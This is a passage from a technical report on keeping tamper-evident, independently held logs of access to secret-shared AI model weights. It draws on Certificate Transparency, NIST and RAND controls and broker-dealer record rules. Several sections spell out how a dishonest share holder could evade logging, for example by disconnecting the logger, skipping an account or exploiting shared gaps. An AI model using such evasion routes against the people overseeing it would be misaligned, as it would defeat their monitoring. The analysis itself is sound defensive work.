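|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
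| Checkpoints that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Stolen signing key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer traces all four cases of contradictory checkpoints to mistakes, though they looked like split views from outside. In 2016 an operator used a log's key for a test log, in 2017 an operator botched a recovery, and in 2020 an operator connected a test system to the production database, which ruined two logs. Two conflicting checkpoints from a share holder's log would therefore prove that the log had failed, but not that the holder had meant to deceive anyone.

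Ayer advises operators to sign and store a checkpoint that covers an entry before issuing a receipt for it. Accountable decryption follows the same order, with the log service releasing its part of the key last. Ayer also recommends simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, and he estimates that all his recommendations together would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

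Software bugs can ruin a log even when its operator acts quickly and openly. IPng launched its Halloumi series of logs in August 2025. A bug in TesseraCT, Google's log software, put incorrect data into one log's Merkle tree at entries 4,357,956 and 4,552,365 (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*). An operator can't correct an old entry without changing the tree's root, which would look like tampering, so IPng retired the log on 8 September and replaced it.

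The problems have continued in 2026. In March, a database behind another of IPng's logs did not recover after a restart, and the operator began to rebuild it from the log's tree, according to *halloumi2026h1 issue* (2026). A log at the certificate authority Sectigo developed a corrupt index, and in April Stradling (2026) reported in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* that the rebuilt index was showing signs of corruption too.

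A share log would avoid some of these difficulties because it would be tiny. Certificate Transparency logs record billions of certificates a year, and operators usually limit each log to certificates that expire within a six-month period so that they can eventually close it. A share log with a few entries a month could stay open for as long as the weights are in use. But it would still be vulnerable to reused keys and badly restored backups, and the parties should agree beforehand how the holder may replace a damaged log. Otherwise, the holder could discard an entry it wants to hide by falsely claiming a software failure.

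### Checking growth and checking entries

A witness verifies that entries have only been added to a log, never changed or removed. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats finding wrongdoing in the entries as a separate task for someone who understands them, and warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." If admin-2 copies a share and gives "backup" as the reason, all five witnesses will sign the checkpoint. They will also sign if admin-2's read is never logged, because the earlier entries are still unchanged.

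The existing systems depend on someone outside the log who can recognise a bad entry.

| Log | What an entry records | Who can recognise a bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A certificate for a website | The website's owner |
| Go checksum database | The hash of one version of a module | Anyone, if the same version appears with two hashes |
| Sigstore | A signature made under someone's identity | The owner of that identity |
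| Key transparency | A user's encryption key | The user |
| Share reads | Who read a share, when and why | The developer, if it knows which reads it approved |

In Certificate Transparency, a website's owner could be harmed by a fraudulent certificate, doesn't work for the certificate authority, and knows which certificates it requested. The model's developer is in a similar position for reads that need its approval. It can spot a log entry for a read it never authorised, but it can't tell whether an authorised backup also produced a second copy, because only the holder of the share knows that.

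The developer should read the whole log rather than search it. An ordinary transparency log can't prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so a dishonest operator could leave one out. Reading every entry is a large job for certificate logs, and Ayer's company, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database to do it. Reading a share server's log would take a few minutes a month.

### Why unlogged certificates fail but unlogged copies work

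Certificate Transparency works mainly because browsers reject certificates that don't have enough receipts. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, December 2025) reported that 16 certificate authorities had recently issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Most had used logs that not all browsers recognised yet, and at least one had damaged the receipts while copying them. Browsers rejected these certificates even though the authorities were trying to comply, so an authority that deliberately skipped the logs would have little chance of getting a certificate accepted.

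At that time, certificate authorities could still issue unlogged certificates to customers who didn't need them to work in browsers. Chrome's rules for authorities changed in June 2026, and DigiCert now tells customers that every publicly trusted certificate must be logged. Customers who want to keep certificates out of public view have to use a private system that browsers don't trust by default.

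Nothing checks a copied share for a log receipt the way a browser checks a certificate. B can combine A's share with its own without a receipt, and the stolen model can then run without one. Preventing this would require every computer to refuse weights that lack a valid log entry, and a thief can use one that doesn't. Accountable decryption is the nearest substitute because it withholds the key until an entry exists, but it can't control what happens to the share after A decrypts it.

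Chrome stops requiring receipts if it hasn't been able to update its list of logs for 70 days, so that outdated browsers can still open websites that use newer logs. A developer protecting a share would probably keep requiring receipts and accept an outage, since an attacker could otherwise block the connection to the log and wait for the requirement to lapse.

### Publishing hashes or checkpoints instead of entries

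Records of share reads are sensitive, unlike certificates, which are mostly public anyway. Account names would identify the people worth bribing or hacking. The times could show when the developer deploys a new model, and the machine names and number of servers would reveal part of the system's architecture. The developer might object to publication more strongly than the holder would.

One solution is to publish a hash of each entry. Sigsum works in roughly this way, logging a hash and a signature but not the data itself. However, a plain hash would not hide the details of a share read, because the entries are too easy to guess. If an outsider knows 100 account names and 10 likely reasons, the 2.6 million seconds in a month give about 2.6 billion possible entries, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all within seconds to find a match. The holder can prevent this by adding a long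 random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping that number private. The public would still see how many reads there were and roughly when.

The log's holder can also keep the entire log private and send only checkpoints to the witnesses. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted as a standard, sets rules for such a log. The holder must declare the longest permitted interval between checkpoints, so the witnesses can detect a late one. It must also name its witnesses, and a witness that it operates itself doesn't count. If the interval is one hour, the holder can backdate an entry by at most an hour plus the time the witnesses take to respond.

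Checkpoints still reveal the log's size. If it grows from four entries to five between two checkpoints on 9 March, the witnesses know that something was logged that day. Mih allows holders to add dummy entries but doesn't specify how. A holder could write one entry every 15 minutes, either a real read or a dummy, so every day would show 96 entries. Extra reads would have to wait for a later slot or share one.

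Mih states that a log of this type proves completeness, in the narrow sense that an auditor who receives entries 1 to 96 can verify that the holder hasn't left out number 17. The proof doesn't show that every read has an entry, and Mih acknowledges that the holder could also keep a second, secret log.

To review March, the developer's auditor would need the checkpoints and every entry for the month, including the dummies, with the random numbers that went into the entries' hashes. The auditor would rebuild the tree, compare its root with the one the witnesses signed, and match the real reads to the developer's approvals. If A stores shares for several developers, it could hand over full entries for one developer's shares and only hashes for the rest. But the auditor couldn't rule out that one of those hashes hid a read of that developer's share unless another trusted party had inspected the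 remaining entries.

Witnesses can't supply the contents of log entries because they never had them. If A says in a dispute that it has lost entry 17, the signed checkpoint shows how many entries the log had, but nobody can recover the contents of entry 17 from it. The developer, or someone acting for it, therefore needs to receive a copy of each entry when A writes it, though the copy can be encrypted.

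## What independent custody of the log would require

A copy of holder A's log is most useful in a dispute if it comes from someone neither A nor the developer controls. This log custodian would store the entries and could testify to their contents. Current AI security standards don't require a custodian, but those standards and the rules for US financial firms already include many of the powers a custodian would need.

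### What NIST asks of organisations that keep logs

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of security measures called controls. Organisations choose the controls that suit a system and fill in details such as time limits.

Several controls protect audit records from the people whose actions they record. Organisations should store the records on a physically different system, so that an intruder who takes over a server doesn't also get its log. They should let only a few privileged users manage logging, because administrators under audit could switch it off or change the records. They can also require two people to approve moving or deleting records, and NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder.

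Holder A could comply with all of this without involving anybody outside the company. The second system could be in the next room, and both people who approve a deletion could report to the same manager.

Many systems aren't required to store logs separately. According to Open Security Architecture, a website that lists the controls, separate storage is part of only the High baseline, the set of controls for the most sensitive systems. None of the baselines include two-person approval for deleting logs, so it is optional.

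NIST also requires the organisation to alert designated staff when logging fails, within a time limit the organisation sets, and to decide what else to do. It may shut the system down, overwrite the oldest records, stop generating records or take no further action. An optional control requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way of logging is available. If a share holder stopped generating records but kept its server running, it could copy the share without leaving a record in the log.

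Organisations also choose which events to log. NIST asks them to explain why their choice would support a later investigation, but lets them keep the logging of every file access switched off to avoid slowing the system. A separate control covers organisations that exchange audit information, but it requires them only to coordinate and doesn't give either one custody of the other's log. NIST added three controls to the catalogue in August 2025. One sets a format for log records, but none covers who keeps them.

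### Standards for model weights

RAND's third security level is the first to cover insiders. Each copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The developer fixes the number of copies in advance and records each time someone copies the weights. At the fourth level, hardware prevents changes to the monitoring logs. The logs could, for instance, pass through a data diode, a device that carries data in only one direction, to a network with no other connections. An administrator could still send false entries through the diode but couldn't reach entries already on the other side.

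RAND's list of possible attacks includes thefts carried out with the "known cooperation of some or all of the executive leaders". But its recommendations are for AI organisations to carry out themselves, so the same leaders would be in charge of the safeguards. RAND does advise telling employees how to contact an outside body, such as the FBI, about suspicious access if a senior official is involved. That helps only if an employee notices the copying and is willing to report it.

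The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for RAND's fifth and highest security level calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations, especially those involving protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted of five staff grades. The organisation can enforce this with approval software or by splitting a key between them. Thiergart and colleagues present the two-person rule as protection against a single compromised person, and both people can work for the same organisation.

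The draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds guidance to ten of NIST's control families, but not to audit and accountability. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most other controls to existing government baselines. The complete version is due to build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates several other federal standards. Unless one of those standards requires two-person approval for deleting logs, an organisation could need two people to handle the weights but only one to delete the record of their actions.

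Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep an internal register of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights, and must control and monitor access to those devices. This register would be a good starting point for a custodian, but the code leaves it with the developer and doesn't require outside custody of the access records.

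### Outside access to brokers' records

Financial regulation comes closer to independent custody. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission tells broker-dealers how to preserve their business records. Under the older version of the rule, a firm that kept records only in electronic form needed an outside party with its own access to them. According to the Federal Register (2022), this party had to promise regulators that it would help them get the records, and it had to produce a readable copy if the firm failed to do so.

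Firms complained that this access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats", and the Commission proposed to let a senior officer of the firm make the promise instead of an outside party. NCC Group, the security company that reviewed AWS's Nitro System, objected that an independent route to the records gave firms a clear incentive to cooperate from the start. 17a-4, LLC also defended the outside party's role, though clients paid it for that service. The final rule lets each firm choose between an executive and an unaffiliated outside party.

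For holders of weight shares, that choice would defeat the purpose, because the executive who promises to produce the log might be the one who ordered the copying. The older rule is the better precedent because it gave an outsider direct access and a duty to regulators that the firm couldn't cancel by refusing to cooperate.

The broker-dealer rules are a weaker precedent for what the log should record. Firms can comply by keeping an audit trail that covers the creation, modification and deletion of each record, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The Federal Register's list doesn't include reading, so a firm's audit trail could meet the requirement without showing that an employee had copied every file.

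### Separating the custodian from the holder

Suppose company C keeps A's log. A must not own C or be able to give orders to C's staff. The two must not share a parent company either, because its managers could instruct both. C also needs funding that A cannot cut off. If A pays the whole fee and can cancel the contract at a month's notice, C has a reason to overlook an entry that is awkward for A. The developer and the holders could instead pay jointly for a fixed term that no single holder can end.

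Legal independence achieves little if A's administrators can log in to C's systems. C therefore needs its own administrators and its own way of verifying their identities. If C's staff logged in through A's identity service, A could impersonate them. An outside IT contractor serving both companies would create the same problem, even if neither company intended it.

C should create its signing keys on its own hardware and never give A a copy, or A could produce entries that appeared to come from C. The machines that store the log also have to be outside A's control. If C rents them from the cloud provider that hosts A's server, the provider could alter both the original record and the copy.

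A contract that only says a third party stores the log doesn't guarantee independent custody. The SEC describes broker-dealers that keep their records on a cloud provider's servers but retain control of the recordkeeping system and access to the records. The SEC lets these providers make a different promise from the traditional one. Under the same arrangement, A could still decide what was on the disks C owned.

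The developer could act as custodian. It is independent of the holders and has the strongest interest in finding a theft. But it would then be both accuser and keeper of the evidence, and an accused holder could claim that the developer had withheld entries that explained a suspicious read. If the developer adopted secret sharing to assure others that it can't use the model alone, someone else also has to monitor its requests.

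### Recording access before it happens

C must receive the log entry before A gets access. C could ensure this by running the log service in the key-release protocol described earlier, because A can't decrypt its share until that service sends its part of the key.

Other kinds of access need a similar barrier. If A rents its storage, the parties could set up the cloud account so that nobody can create a snapshot or restore a backup without C's approval. This would extend the two-person rule of Thiergart and colleagues across two organisations, with one of the two people working for C. C would only have to record the request and check that the developer had approved it, not judge whether a snapshot was a good idea.

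A controls the snapshot software on hardware it owns, so it could make snapshots without C's approval. C also cannot stop a program that is already running on A's server from reading the decrypted share from memory. For these reads, C has to rely on reports from A's machine or on protected hardware that runs only approved software.

### Noticing when entries stop

A's server should send records at fixed times even when there is no access to log, so that C can tell an idle server from a disconnected one. The interval between records affects how much A can copy before C raises an alarm. Suppose the server sends a record every 15 minutes and C raises an alarm after two missed records. If A disconnects the logger just after a record, it has 30 minutes before the alarm. A link of 10 gigabits per second can carry 2.25 TB in that time, which is more than the 2 TB that A has to copy if each weight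 fits in 16 bits.

With a record every minute, the same rule would leave A two minutes, enough to send 150 GB, or about 7.5% of those 2 TB. A could still copy the share to a local disk and send it later, but the missing records would show which period to investigate.

NIST describes real-time alerts as ones that arrive within seconds, so a two-minute limit is not technically ambitious. Deciding how to respond to an alarm is harder, because network faults will cause some alarms and shutting down the model each time would be expensive. As a compromise, C could immediately refuse new key releases and give A an hour to deliver the missing records, which the server should have numbered and stored locally. If any numbers are still missing after that, C would report the gap to the developer.

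These records show that the logger is running, but not that it is logging everything. A could program it to send a record every minute but ignore one account.

### Listing and testing every way to read the share

C can't notice a missing record unless it knows which records to expect. Holder A, its cloud provider and the developer therefore need to agree on a list of every way to read the share, with the record each should produce and the party that writes it. NIST similarly says that event logging should include every protocol the system supports. The Entra flaw and, if outside researchers are right, the attack on Azure API Management involved older interfaces that would have been easy to leave off such a list.

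Emergency accounts are also easy to overlook. Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may give certain people "break glass" access, which can include every relevant encryption key. These people may work in technical operations, in the legal department or with law enforcement. The list should also cover crash dumps, repairs and disks that leave the building. Someone can remove a disk without logging in, so the best record of it may come from a door lock or a camera. NIST recommends comparing audit records with physical access records for similar reasons.

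The list will go out of date whenever somebody changes the system. RAND suggests, at its fourth level, waiting at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles weights take effect, so that several people have time to object. If C were told of each change at the start of that delay, it could ask, before the new path opened, what new record to expect.

C can then test each path by having someone read the share, or a test file stored in the same way, at times that A's logging staff don't know. If C plants 300 test reads on one path and all of them appear in the log, C can be 95% confident that the path misses less than about 1% of reads, because a path that missed 1% would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of logging all 300. If one of the 300 were missing, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

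This result applies only to the path tested. If C spread the 300 reads evenly over six paths and every read appeared in the log, it could conclude only that the miss rate on any given path was probably below about 6%. Even 300 successful tests on each of the six paths would give C no information about a seventh path that nobody had listed.

The calculation also assumes that each test has the same chance of failing as a real read. If C ran all its tests in March, they wouldn't reveal a fault that lasted for two weeks in September, so C should spread them over the year. If A deliberately turns off logging only when it copies the share, every test will succeed. Test reads measure accidental gaps and can expose a dishonest holder only if its method of hiding reads also affects the tests.

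RAND recommends a related test at its fourth level. Software inside the protected environment keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address, while a team looks for other ways out by hand. The test is meant to find holes in the isolation, but C could also check whether each attempt left an entry in the log.

Decoys are another option. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when somebody opens it, though RAND adds that many experts think decoys don't work. Decoys would be unusually easy to make for secret-shared weights. A single share looks like random numbers, so 8 TB of random numbers would make a convincing fake. An intruder might take the wrong file, but A's own managers would know which file the server uses and could avoid the decoy.

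### Comparing records from different sources

No single record covers every path, so C should get records directly from each party that writes them. It could compare key releases from the log service, snapshot events from the cloud provider, entries from the backup product and the developer's list of approvals. For a rented server that only stores its share in encrypted form, a month might look like this:

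| Date | Event | Who recorded it | Developer's approval | What C does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Key release to A's server | Log service | Deployment | Nothing |
| 9 March | admin-2 creates a snapshot | Cloud provider | None | Asks A to explain |
| 17 March | backup-1 creates a snapshot and a backup | Cloud provider and backup product | Scheduled backup | Nothing |
| 24 March | Someone restores the backup to a new server | Backup product | None | Asks A to explain, and looks for a key release to the new server |
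| 28 March | Key release to A's server | Log service | Migration | Nothing |

The backup product's entry for the 24 March event shows that a second copy of the encrypted share exists. If the log service has no record of a key release for the new server, the copy is probably still unreadable, unless A saved the key from an earlier release. With only one of the two logs, C would either miss the copy or be unable to judge how serious it was.

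C should note when each record arrives, so that it doesn't depend entirely on A's clock. C also needs to get the records directly from the cloud provider, because otherwise A could remove the snapshot of 9 March before C saw it.

Comparing the logs of different holders helps less when the logs tend to fail together. Suppose holders A and B each copy their share, and each log has a 0.5 chance of detecting the copy. If the logs fail independently, both copies go undetected with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the developer detects at least one with probability 0.75. But if A and B use the same backup product, and a single gap in its logging causes every failure, B's copy goes undetected whenever A's does. Both then go undetected with probability 0.5, so the second log doesn't improve the developer's chance of detecting a copy.

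Most real pairs of logs would fall between fully independent failures and fully shared ones. Suppose each log misses a copy 50% of the time overall. If a shared gap hides both copies 30% of the time and the logs otherwise fail independently, both copies go unrecorded about 36% of the time. The difference between independent and shared failures grows with the number of holders. If three holders all have to copy their shares, independent logs would miss every copy 12.5% of the time, while logs that fail only through one shared gap would miss every copy 50% of the time.

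These figures apply better to intruders and careless staff than to conspirators. If A and B know about the shared gap, they will use it every time and never be detected. The developer can make this harder by requiring holders to use different cloud providers, logging software and backup products, but C will then have more paths to test.

### How long to keep the log

NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep audit records. For shares, C should keep every log entry until the developer confirms that the weights no longer need protection, and then for long enough to allow a lawsuit. An entry's age shouldn't determine when C deletes it, because old copies that the holders kept can still be useful after the shares are replaced.

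Storage cost is not an obstacle to independent custody. One record per minute adds up to about 450 megabytes a year, assuming 850 bytes per record, the average size of a standard Linux audit record in the tests described earlier.

C might go out of business before then. Its contract should name a successor and require C to hand over the whole log, which the successor can check against the checkpoints signed by outside witnesses. NIST also recommends planning for old file formats, either by converting records or by keeping equipment that can read them.

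If the log becomes evidence in court, A's lawyers will ask who could have changed it. NIST defines a chain of custody as a record of each person who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and why. C should keep such a record of its staff's access to the log from the first day, since it can't reliably reconstruct one after a dispute begins.

### A right to report

A custodian is of little use to the developer if it needs A's permission to reveal an unexplained read. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had embedded outside assessors with some access to internal material and some freedom to publish, which is a partial precedent for stronger rights. Those assessors don't keep logs of who reads the weights, so a custodian would need terms written for that job.

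A holder may want the right to delay or redact C's reports. A delay may be reasonable before a public report, but C should tell the developer about an unexplained snapshot immediately, because the developer may still have time to replace the shares before B copies its own. Redactions that remove the account name or the time of a read are also a problem, so C should give the developer the full details and negotiate redactions only for the public version.

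C also needs a duty to report, not only a right. If reporting were optional, A could pay C to say nothing without C breaking its contract. The outside party under the old rule 17a-4 had such a duty towards regulators. C could also sign a short monthly statement that it had received all the expected records and found no unexplained reads. Its staff might be more reluctant to sign a false statement than to keep quiet, and a missing statement would alert the developer. If the developer made the suspicious request, C should report to the other holders or to a regulator.

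### Objections to a custodian

The custodian, C, could join the conspiracy and release a key without making an entry, as any log service could. But A and B would need C's help to decrypt their shares for the first time, and the developer can split C's part of the key among several custodians. If A later bribes C to delete an old entry, the deletion will contradict the witnesses' checkpoints.

This reply is much weaker for a server that runs the model, because A can copy the decrypted share from memory without corrupting C.

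The broker-dealers' complaint about security threats applies here too. A custodian that stores the logs and key parts for every holder would be an obvious target for a state intelligence agency. An intruder who stole C's key part for A would still need A's part and the encrypted share, and with all three would have only one share. But if C serves both A and B, breaking into C brings the intruder closer to both shares. The developer should use a different custodian for each holder's keys.

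That seems to conflict with the need to compare records from all the holders in one place. The developer can resolve this by having several companies each release keys for one holder, and another company receive all the holders' records but no keys. Someone who broke into that last company would learn a great deal about the system but couldn't decrypt anything.

C would learn the sensitive details that make the log unsuitable for publication. Encrypting each entry so that only the developer can read it would hide these details, but C then couldn't match snapshots to approvals. A better compromise is to replace names with code numbers. C can then see that account 17 created a snapshot without approval, and A has to identify the account holder only if C asks for an explanation. A should deposit a sealed list of names and their numbers in advance so that it can't reassign a number later. C would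 still learn the dates of deployments, so its staff would need confidentiality agreements and background checks.

Finally, an outage at the custodian could stop the model. If C's service is down 1% of the time, A can't decrypt its share for a total of more than three and a half days a year. Servers that are already running would continue, so the outage matters only if one has to restart. If five services each had the same 1% failure rate and any three could release a key, A would be unable to get a key for only about five minutes a year, assuming the services fail independently. If all five ran on the same cloud platform, one fault could stop them together.

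A might ask for an emergency key that works without C. NIST similarly lets organisations act without waiting for two people's approval when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. An hour-long outage of a language model will rarely meet that standard. An emergency key would also be the easiest way for A to decrypt its share without a log entry, so if the parties insist on one, someone other than A should keep it. They could put it in a sealed container at a bank or a notary's office, which would record every visit.
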